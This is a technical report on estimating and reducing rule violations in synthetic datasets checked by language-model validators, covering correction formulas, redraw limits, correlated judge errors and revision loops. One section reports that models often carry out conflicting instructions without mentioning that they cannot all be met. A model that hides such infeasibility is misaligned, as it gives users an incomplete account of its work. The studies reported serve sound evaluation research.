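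In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) found that judges can repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. Four judges assessed 320 texts from two simulated human-resources applications, with 90 runs per text and randomness set as low as possible. Their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. The judges also had to justify each verdict, and for word-count rules the justification usually included a count. The most common count appeared in only 19% of runs on average for one application's 200-word limit, and in 30% for the other application's word limit. For a rule requiring at least two project examples, which a judge can quote from the text, the reasons matched in 96% of runs.

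The verdicts stayed the same because a count can vary and still fall on the same side of the limit. A judge that counts the same text as 155 words, then 171, then 148 will answer "under 200" each time. That answer is correct if the text is well below the limit, but a text of 205 words could pass just as consistently. Shergadwala measured only consistency and did not check the verdicts against true counts, so the study doesn't give an error rate. The judges were also older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The method is still useful as an inexpensive test. A user can ask the validator for the number behind its verdict, run it five times and see whether the number changes.

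Current models are more reliable but still inconsistent on some easy tasks. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find simple, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

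Those figures probably overstate the problem for a text validator. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The models were also answering questions rather than judging records. But some of the questions test strict formatting rules and prohibitions, and for any model, a 97% score on one pass through a test set doesn't mean that it gets the same 97% right every time.

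### From the pass share to the violation rate

Once generation starts, the builder sees how many records the validator passes, but not how many obey the rules. The measured error rates connect the two. Let *p* be the share of generated records that pass. These records come from two groups: violating records that slip through, which make up *v* × *f* of the total, and valid records that the validator correctly accepts, which make up (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*). So

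*p* = *vf* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *r*) − *v*(1 − *r* − *f*)

and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (1 − *r* − *p*) / (1 − *r* − *f*).

The denominator is *J*. Suppose *f* is 0.2, *r* is 0.05 and the validator passes 72.5% of records. Then *v* = (0.95 − 0.725) / 0.75 = 0.3, so 30% of the generated records break a rule, slightly more than the 27.5% that the validator rejected.

With a better generator, the rejection share overstates the violation rate instead. If only 1% of records break a rule, the same validator rejects 5.75% of them, and about six in seven of those rejections are valid records. The rejection share equals the true violation rate *v* only when *v* is 20%, where missed violations and rejections of valid records cancel out.

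Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in *f* and *r*. If the rates in the example came from 100 violating and 100 valid records, and *p* from 10,000 verdicts, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval for *v* of about 24% to 35%. Nearly all of that width comes from estimating *f* and *r* on only 200 labeled records, so another 10,000 verdicts would barely narrow the interval.

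The split of labels between violating and valid records also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then dividing the rest according to the error rates and the pass share. In the example, their rule would assign about 86 of 200 labels to violating records and 114 to valid ones.

A builder could also skip the validator and have people label 200 random records. If 30% of these broke a rule, the interval would be about 24% to 37%, so in this example the 10,000 verdicts add very little precision. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven judges they tested, estimating directly from the human labels was more precise than using those labels to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, a calibrated GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

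*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments. For each pair, the model judged whether the two comments, which came from different reviews of a scientific paper, made a similar point. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the correction uses these rates. To get an interval, the researchers recomputed the result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. Their main stated assumption is that the error rates are the same across all the pairs.

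### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *J*, so a weak validator magnifies errors in the inputs. In the block-stacking test, *J* was 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the pass share moves the estimate of *v* by about seven points. The formula is undefined when *J* is 0.

Small counts cause similar problems. The study of recommended titles had only three labels for titles outside the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. A negative *v* means that the validator passed more records than the measured *f* and *r* allow. Collecting more labels is the right response, because rounding *v* up to zero leaves the faulty error rates in place.

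Using error rates measured on other data is a more serious risk, because the corrected result can look precise even when it is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge biology exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same pair of error rates for both models placed it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction failed because the judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A team that changes its generator but keeps its old values of *f* and *r* takes the same risk.

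Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval, but this doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction still placed Gemma clearly behind, even though the two models were almost equally accurate.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled set contains a different share of violations from the full dataset, provided the validator's error rates are the same on both. A builder can therefore add extra violations to the labelled set, but they have to be as hard to catch as the natural ones. If they are too obvious, *f* will be too low, and so will the corrected *v*.

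### Newer estimators

Several newer methods combine a small labelled sample with many validator verdicts differently. One of the most useful, PPI++, adjusts the violation rate that people found in the sample. Suppose people find violations in 28% of 200 random records, and the validator passes 74% of those records but only 72.5% of the whole batch. The sample apparently had a slightly lower violation rate than the rest of the batch, so the true rate is probably above 28%. PPI++ multiplies the 1.5-point gap by a weight, calculated from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, and adds the result to the 28%. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate becomes 29.2%. As *J* approaches zero, so does the weight, and the estimate approaches the rate from the human labels instead of becoming erratic.

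*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPI++ and two closely related methods with the classic correction on Chatbot Arena data. With labels for 10% of the comparisons, or about 40 to 50 each, the newer methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The classic correction's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they provided almost no information. The judges in this test were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and the classic correction does worst with weak judges.

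PPI++ requires the labelled records to be a random sample of the batch. Using a set with planted violations would bias the estimate. A builder therefore needs planted violations to test each rule and a separate random sample to estimate *v*.

With very few labels, restricting the judge's possible error rates can improve the estimate of the violation rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the labelled data make plausible. The method's squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when it also grouped records by the judge's confidence. The estimate is somewhat biased if a range excludes the true error rate.

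Often a builder needs to know only whether *v* is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical test for this. Suppose the limit is 10%, with *f* and *r* at 0.2 and 0.05 as before. If exactly 10% of records violated the rules, the validator would reject 12.5% of records. With 100 labels of each kind and 10,000 verdicts, the test sets its threshold lower, at about 9.2%, to allow for uncertainty. If the validator rejects a smaller share than this, the builder can conclude that *v* is below 10%. A generator at or above the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing the test.

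### Auditing the accepted records

Checking the finished dataset requires new labels, because every record in it has passed the validator and none of these corrections can work from the same verdicts. The builder draws a random sample from the accepted records and has people check it without seeing the validator's comments. For rules that a program can test, the program can check every record instead of a sample.

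If an audit of 300 accepted records finds no violations, the same formula as before puts the violation rate among accepted records below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In a dataset of 50,000 records, that still allows up to about 500 bad ones. Lowering the bound to 50 would require auditing about 3,000 records and finding no violations. If the audit of 300 finds six violations, the best estimate is 2%, or 1,000 records, and the upper bound is nearly 2,000.

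These figures assume that the auditors catch every violation. If they catch only three in four, a clean audit of 300 could still leave up to about 660 bad records, instead of 500. One way to estimate the auditors' catch rate is to plant a few violations in the audit sample and count how many they find.

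## How many violations remain after filtering and redrawing

An audit measures the violation rate of a finished dataset. A builder who knows *v*, *f* and *r* can predict that rate before the full run and see which specifications will produce most of the bad records. A specification is the set of rules and details that the generator receives for one record.

### What one filter leaves behind

Suppose the pipeline throws away every rejected record. The previous section's formula for the pass share has two parts, *vf* for violating records and (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*) for valid ones. Dividing the first part by the total gives

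residual violation rate = *vf* / (*vf* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*)).

In that section's example, with *v* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, the yield was 72.5%, so the validator accepts 725 of every 1,000 generated records. Of those 725, 60 (8.3%) are bad.

For a hard specification, with *v* = 0.9, the same validator accepts 180 of the 900 violating records and 95 of the 100 valid ones, so 65% of the accepted records violate the specification. The validator still catches 80% of violations, but violating records outnumber valid ones nine to one before filtering.

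Filtering multiplies the ratio of violating to valid records by *f*/(1 − *r*), which is 0.21 here, whatever the value of *v*. A ratio of 3 to 7 becomes about 0.09 to 1, and a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes about 1.9 to 1.

The same factor gives the highest *f* that meets a target residual rate. For a target of 5% with *r* at 0.05, *f* can be as high as 11.7% when *v* is 0.3, but only 0.56% when *v* is 0.9. Few language-model validators come close to 0.56%, so it may be easier to improve the generator. With the same validator, a better prompt that lowers *v* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the residual rate from 65% to 17%.

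### Redrawing until a record passes

Many pipelines replace each discarded record by drawing new ones until one passes. The average number of draws is one divided by the yield, or 1.4 draws for the ordinary specification above and 3.6 for the hard one.

Each draw is a new attempt with the same *v*, *f* and *r*, so for a given specification, a record that passes on the fifth draw is no more likely to be valid than one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a valid output is the valid share of accepted outputs multiplied by the chance that at least one draw has passed. More draws increase only the second of these. For the hard specification, the chance that a slot holds a valid record rises from 9.5% after one draw to at most 34.5%, while the chance that it holds a bad one rises from 18% to at most 65.5%.

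Redrawing does change the dataset as a whole. Suppose 800 slots have the ordinary specification and 200 have the hard one:

| | Records admitted | Of which bad | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, ordinary | 580 | 48 | 8.3% |
| One draw, hard | 55 | 36 | 65% |
| One draw, all | 635 | 84 | 13% |
| Redrawn, ordinary | 800 | 66 | 8.3% |
| Redrawn, hard | 200 | 131 | 65% |
| Redrawn, all | 1,000 | 197 | 20% |

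The overall rate of bad records has risen from 13% to 20%, although neither specification's rate has changed, because the hard specification now supplies 20% of the records instead of 9%. Two-thirds of the bad records come from the hard specification.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this kind of concentration in solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution, then asked experts to recheck solutions that had passed. The experts found 28% wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the last group marked only 24% and 13% wrong, so rechecking with a second model would have missed many of the errors.

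The calculation assumes that *f* and *r* are the same for every specification, but they often differ. Iyengar found that a language model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. That pattern makes the concentration weaker than the table suggests, and the opposite pattern would make it stronger. A builder with a few very hard specifications should measure the error rates for those separately.

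### The ceiling on redrawing

The most detailed evidence comes from code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected at least 200 solutions to each short Python task in HumanEval and at least 50 to each in MBPP. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier. These tests run a solution and compare its output with the expected output. They then used the much larger test sets from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of the passing solutions were actually correct.

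Among solutions that passed, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. This share, which Stroebl and colleagues call a false positive rate, is the residual violation rate in this report. The false-pass rate *f*, the share of wrong solutions that pass, was lower for weaker models. Using the same HumanEval data, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

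The formula reconciles the two findings. The original tests reject no correct solutions, so *r* is 0. If 90% of the weak model's solutions and 15% of the strong model's are wrong, the residual rates are about 12% and 5%. The weak model's rate is higher because it makes many more errors, even though the tests catch its errors far more reliably.

This limits what redrawing can achieve. For many weaker models, the solutions that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempts, and no number of draws can close that gap.

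Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many draws are worthwhile when a false pass does harm. They scored a correct solution as 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models, even though the score ignored the compute used for drawing. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to draw at all.

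Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the limit is so low. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of solutions correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests have an *f* of 0.25 and an *r* of 0. These figures imply the following for every 100 tasks:

| Draw | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% |
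| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first draw, so later draws go mainly to hard ones. From the third draw on, the tests accept more wrong solutions than correct ones. If a wrong record does as much harm as a correct one does good, the builder should stop after two draws. But a low cap leaves the dataset without hard cases, which may be the ones it needs most. A pipeline that keeps drawing should at least log the draw on which each record passed, so that auditors can start with the records that passed late.

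The verifiers in this study were programs, so programmatic checks can pass bad work too. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that also converted those numbers to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers. Wrong solutions that passed also broke the prompt's style rules, such as naming conventions and line-length limits, more often than correct solutions did. A record that breaks one rule may therefore be more likely to break others.

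Drawing more solutions did not close the gap between automatic and manual scores in mathematics either, according to *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

### Stricter thresholds and best-of-N selection

Some validators give a score, and the builder chooses the score a record needs to pass. Raising this threshold lowers *f* but raises *r*. The validator's ROC curve plots 1 − *r* against *f* for every possible threshold.

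In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this curve to compare two methods. Rejection sampling, as they define it, draws outputs until one has a score that reaches the threshold. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. They prove that, for a given prompt, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the generator's accuracy and the ROC curve.

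Their main results apply when the curve is concave, meaning that each time the threshold is loosened, the newly admitted records are a worse mix than those admitted the time before. In that case, a stricter threshold never makes the accepted outputs worse, and rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

With unlimited draws, the two methods reach the same accuracy, which depends on the slope of the curve at its strictest end, the value that (1 − *r*)/*f* approaches as *f* goes to zero. If this slope is 20, the residual rate for the hard specification can't fall below 31%, however strict the threshold. The rate can fall to zero if some valid records score higher than any violating record.

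Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from a few draws can't predict results from many. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers with few draws, but their results diverged as the number of draws grew. A builder can therefore learn little about a strict threshold from a preview run with a lenient one, and has to measure *f* and *r* at the threshold the gate will use.

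Best-of-N also enforces strict rules poorly because it always returns a record, even when every draw breaks a rule. With *v* = 0.9 and four draws, this happens 66% of the time, and even a perfect scorer must then pick a bad record. The gate therefore still needs a threshold so that it can reject all four.

### When more votes help

A builder can also ask several validators about each record. As with repeated runs of one validator, this helps much only if they miss different violations. The table gives the residual rates for three validators, each with *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, whose false rejections are independent:

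| Who must pass the record | Misses | *f* | *r* | Residual, *v* = 0.3 | Residual, *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | – | 20% | 5% | 8.3% | 65% |
| Two of three | Independent | 10.4% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 49% |
| All three | Independent | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Two of three | Identical | 20% | 0.7% | 7.9% | 64% |
| All three | Identical | 20% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 68% |

If three validators miss the same violations, requiring all three to pass a record makes the dataset slightly worse, because the extra validators reject more valid records and catch no more violations.

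A voting rule lowers the residual rate only if it lowers *f*/(1 − *r*). Iyengar proved an equivalent condition for majority votes and tested it with verdicts from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and final accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

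Majority voting also lets more violations through when each validator accepts most of them. The plain GPT-4.1 judge that Su and colleagues tested accepted 81% of violations. A majority vote of three independent judges with that rate would accept 91%.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on students' Python programs. Most of the models caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected raised the catch rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but it left *f* at 69%. Jain and colleagues needed labelled data to find the threshold of four, and a different pipeline would need its own threshold.

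### How often judges make the same mistakes

Asking one judge repeatedly helps the least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that the errors in repeated votes from the same judge had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

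Different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were logically related. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Under a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, which here is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, since the test deliberately included items on which people disagree.

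Stronger judges don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies made little difference, as three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.42. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

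Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the weak judges' votes were also less accurate. On the same 400 pairs, a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better.

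Few of these studies tested strict rules, so the exact correlations may not hold for them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closest, since its judges applied written criteria to medical answers. On 92 items that one judge had got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.56 between the validators' misses would remove most of the benefit in the table above. Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of repeated votes to within two percentage points with a beta-binomial model, in which some items can be harder than others for every judge. Under that model, this correlation raises *f* from 0.8% to 10% when all three validators must pass a record. The residual rate is then 4.8% for the ordinary specification and 51% for the hard one.

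Using several models helps more when each works out the answer itself. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, models from different families solved each problem without seeing the candidate answers, and the most common answer was selected. On 30 competition problems, this method chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, the highest rate possible with the available candidates. A majority vote among one model's answers was correct 36.7% of the time, and choosing by a model's scores for the candidates was correct 30% of the time. The jury method works because correct answers agree, while wrong ones tend to differ.

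Pass-or-fail verdicts lose this advantage, since validators that miss a violation all return "pass". A pipeline can recover some of it with a more open question. It can prompt each model to name the product the shop's reply is about, rather than to judge whether the reply addresses the right product, and then compare the answers with the customer's message.

The labelled violations used to measure *f* can also show how many misses the validators share. Suppose each of three validators misses 12 of 60 violations. If their misses were independent, the expected number of violations missed by all three would be about 0.5. If all three miss the same six, *f* for a gate that requires three passes is about 10%, which is the value to use in the residual formula.

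## Revising records from the validator's feedback, and when to stop

A rejected record may be only one small edit away from valid, so a revision loop rewrites it instead of discarding it. This looks most useful for hard specifications, where newly generated records are rarely valid. But rewriting can also break a valid record, so the result depends on the repair rate *a* and the damage rate *d* as well as on the validator.

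### What to send back

The most direct test of feedback on strict rules is very small. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow, each with two to ten rules. With feedback from their verifier, NSVIF, on which rule its text broke and how, GPT-4.1 satisfied all nine instructions in under five rounds. When it received only the information that its text had failed, it did not satisfy three of the instructions within the fifteen rounds allowed, and it needed eleven rounds for a fourth.

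The whole difference came from the harder instructions, since five of the nine took fewer than three rounds with either kind of feedback. Nine instructions are also too few to show which kind works better, because if both worked equally well, three one-sided results would still all favour the same kind a quarter of the time.

Any test of feedback also has to account for the fact that a revision is another attempt, which might succeed without feedback. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reviews studies of repair and finds that those that control for this reach different conclusions about whether the content of the feedback matters. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), one round of feedback naming the broken rule raised the share of fully compliant programs by 8.2 points for Claude and 8.5 for GPT-4o, but those gains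 include whatever a plain retry would have achieved.

Controlled tests give mixed results on whether detailed feedback helps. *DualityCert* (2026) had language models repair faulty claims in quantum field theory, and detailed feedback raised Qwen-Plus's success rate by 8.7 points over retries without feedback content. But *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), which tested code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, found no detectable difference between real error messages and placebo feedback. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), feedback that pointed to the fault produced 16 acceptable repairs in 32 cases, four more than generic resampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

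Much of the disagreement probably comes from the models. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used programs to report every remaining violation, so the accuracy of the feedback was not in doubt. For a word-count rule, the report gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or cut. Nineteen models were each given up to eight revisions per case, with 480 cases for each of three kinds of rule. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

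Model size did not predict success well. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, four times as large, reached 56.0%. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain the gaps either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised drafts written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded on 84.6% and Qwen on 15.8%. Some models hardly responded to requests to change the length. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

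A builder can therefore expect a leading model to act on exact feedback about measurable rules when it revises, but should test a small, cheap model before paying for a loop. The feedback in that study was better than most validators provide, because programs did the counting. If a language model estimates that the shop's 78-word reply has 85 words, its comments won't mention the length.

The comments should also correctly identify where the error is. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models find the first faulty step in their own reasoning and rewrite everything from that step on. The rewrite was two to four times as likely to succeed when the part the model kept was free of errors. A useful comment for the shop would be "The reply has 78 words and needs 80 to 120. Change only the reply." The comment should include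 the complete list of rules, because the revised record must still follow the rules that the original didn't break.

### Fixes that break another rule

Suppose the generator lengthens the 78-word reply by adding "or a refund, if you prefer". The word count is now correct, but the reply contains "refund", the one word the shop bans. A pipeline that rechecks only the failed rule would admit this record, so every revision needs a full check.

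Small risks of breaking other rules add up. If a revision fixes the named fault 80% of the time but has a 3% chance of breaking each of the shop's six other rules, only 67% of the revised records meet all seven. The repair rate *a* for this loop is therefore 0.67, because *a* counts only records that meet every rule.

The wording of the revision prompt affects how much revision lowers accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering their answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change of answer made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The models received no new evidence, so the test isolates the effect of the wording.

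Extra material in the prompt can also do harm. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The revision broke 28 of them without extra material and 100 when the prompt included an aid written by another model. The damage rate rose from 8% to 28% although the model, the programs and the core instruction stayed the same. Neither *a* nor *d* is a fixed property of a model, so a builder has to measure both again after changing the revision prompt.

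### Rules that no record can satisfy

Suppose the shop adds a rule that each reply must quote the customer's message word for word. This works for the message about the cracked lid. But if a customer writes "I want a refund", no reply can both quote the message and avoid the banned word. For that specification, *v* is 1 and *a* is 0.

Su and colleagues warn that instructions like this could cause endless retries. A lenient validator is a worse problem because it ends the retries by accepting a bad record. If all six versions of a record break a rule, *f* = 0.2 and the verdicts are independent, at least one version will pass 74% of the time. In the log, this will look like a difficult specification that eventually succeeded.

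Language models can often spot such conflicts, but they often don't report them unless asked. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, added contradictory rules to writing instructions. When they asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet whether an instruction contained a conflict, it reached an F1 of 87.3%. When they asked it to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, it mentioned the problem in 45% of cases. GPT-4o responded without any warning in 97.5% of cases. Conflicts between different kinds of rule, like the shop's, were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 92.7% for conflicts within one kind of rule and 74.6% for conflicts between kinds.

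Newer models differ widely in how often they report that a task is infeasible. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted failures on a rule that bans a letter of the alphabet. In about 90% of GPT-5.2's failures, the model responded that the task was infeasible, and its explanation contained the banned letter. Claude 4.7 Opus gave this kind of response in 28 of 146 failures, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 3 of 628. A pipeline that treats such an explanation as another bad draft will send it back for revision and lose the warning.

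The generator therefore needs a permitted way to report that the rules can't be met, such as a separate field that sends the specification to a person. Looking for conflicts before generation is better still. For two of the three kinds of rule that Jiang and colleagues tested, every case came with a human-written response that satisfied all its rules, which proves that the rules can be met together. A builder can write such a response for each combination of rules, but conflicts that depend on the customer's message still have to be checked record by record.

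### When revision makes a batch worse

Wu and colleagues model what happens when a pipeline revises every record in every round, whatever the validator's verdict. Let *Q* be the share of records that are valid before a round. A share *d* of the valid records breaks, and a share *a* of the invalid ones becomes valid, so the valid share after the round is

*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *Q*)*a*.

The change is (1 − *Q*)*a* − *Qd*, which is zero when *Q* = *a*/(*a* + *d*). If the rates stay the same, repeated revision moves the batch towards this level from either side. With *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the level is 83%, so a batch that starts at 70% valid improves and one that starts at 95% gets worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derived the same limit for a model that repeatedly corrects its own answer to one question.

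Reitich writes the condition for a net gain as *a* > *d* × *Q*/(1 − *Q*). If 75% of records are valid (*Q* = 0.75), the repair rate *a* must be more than three times the damage rate *d*. If 95% are valid, it must be more than 19 times the damage rate. A revision step that helped a weak generator can therefore harm the output of a better one, even if *a* and *d* haven't changed.

A net change in accuracy can hide how many correct answers became wrong. In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers to school mathematics problems and made 44 correct ones wrong. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but it lost 19% of the only 230 answers it had right to begin with. Llama 3.1 70B started with much higher accuracy on the reading questions, where it corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong.

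Published totals often don't reveal these rates. In the study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning, GPT-4 had 191 correct answers on 200 problems before revision and 183 after. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have broken 8 correct answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 wrong ones. To find *a* and *d*, a builder has to label the same records before and after revision. The validator's verdicts can't replace these labels, because its errors would be counted as repairs and damage.

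### An extreme case of damage

Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, solve 500 school mathematics problems and then revise every solution. The share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 24.6% after one round of revision and to 11.6% after five.

The researchers set up this failure on purpose by giving the reviser an altered copy of each problem, with a changed number or condition, while the validator used the original. In one problem, a service charged for every 10 minutes. The first solution gave the correct answer, $75, but got only four of the validator's eight votes. In the reviser's copy, the service charged for every 17 minutes, so the revision gave $40, a wrong answer that got six votes and passed.

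When the problems were not altered, five rounds of revision raised the same model's validity from 74.0% to 87.5%. In that setting *a* was 0.42 and *d* was 0.02, compared with 0.32 and 0.79 in the stress test. A real data pipeline would have the same problem as the stress test if the reviser worked from an outdated list of rules or received only part of the record.

The formula predicts the first round of the stress test exactly, since 0.7 × 0.214 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.246. But it predicts that validity will settle at 29%, and validity actually fell to 11.6%, so the rates must have worsened in later rounds. Even in the favourable setting, the repair rate dropped from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors had already been fixed. A value of *a* measured on first revisions may therefore not hold for the fourth.

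To limit the damage, Wu and colleagues built VRR-Stop, which uses the validator's votes to estimate the chance that the current version is valid and revises only while that chance is below *a*/(*a* + *d*). In the stress test, this left 72.2% of solutions valid after an average of 0.72 revisions. That was 60.6 points better than five fixed rounds and 2.2 points better than no revision, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Stopping as soon as most votes were favourable gave 69.0%, so most of the improvement over five fixed rounds comes from not revising every solution.

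Revision can still lower validity when the validator is stronger. With a validator whose *J* was 0.805, five fixed rounds reduced validity from 72.7% to 9.7%. That drop is unsurprising because a pipeline that revises every record doesn't use the verdicts, however good they are. But even a stopping rule given the true values of all the rates ended at 66.3%, also below the untouched drafts. On a set of harder problems, with a *J* of 0.77, the same rule kept validity at its starting level of 79.8%.

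These experiments used older models with three to eight billion parameters, on mathematics, code and tool calls. Validity collapsed in six of the eight settings, but at least four of those six used altered prompts. The damage rates of 62% to 94% there are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model will damage a synthetic record. The formula for the break-even level applies whatever the rates are.

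### Why the pass rate can mislead

A builder watching the loop sees the pass share, which is *f* + *JQ* when the validator judges every version. Here *Q* is the share of records that are valid, *f* is the share of invalid records the validator passes, *r* is the share of valid records it rejects, and *J* is 1 − *f* − *r*. If *f* and *r* stay fixed and *J* is positive, the pass share falls whenever validity falls. It can rise instead only if the validator's error rates change. For example, if validity drops from 70% to 60% while *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because the revised records are harder to judge, and *r* stays at 0.05, the pass share rises from 72.5% to 77%.

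The validator's error rates change over rounds. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, judge and revise their own answers to reasoning problems. In later rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers (*f* fell) but also rejected more of the correct ones (*r* rose). Selection probably explains part of this, because a correct answer still in the loop after several rounds is likely to be one that the model tends to reject.

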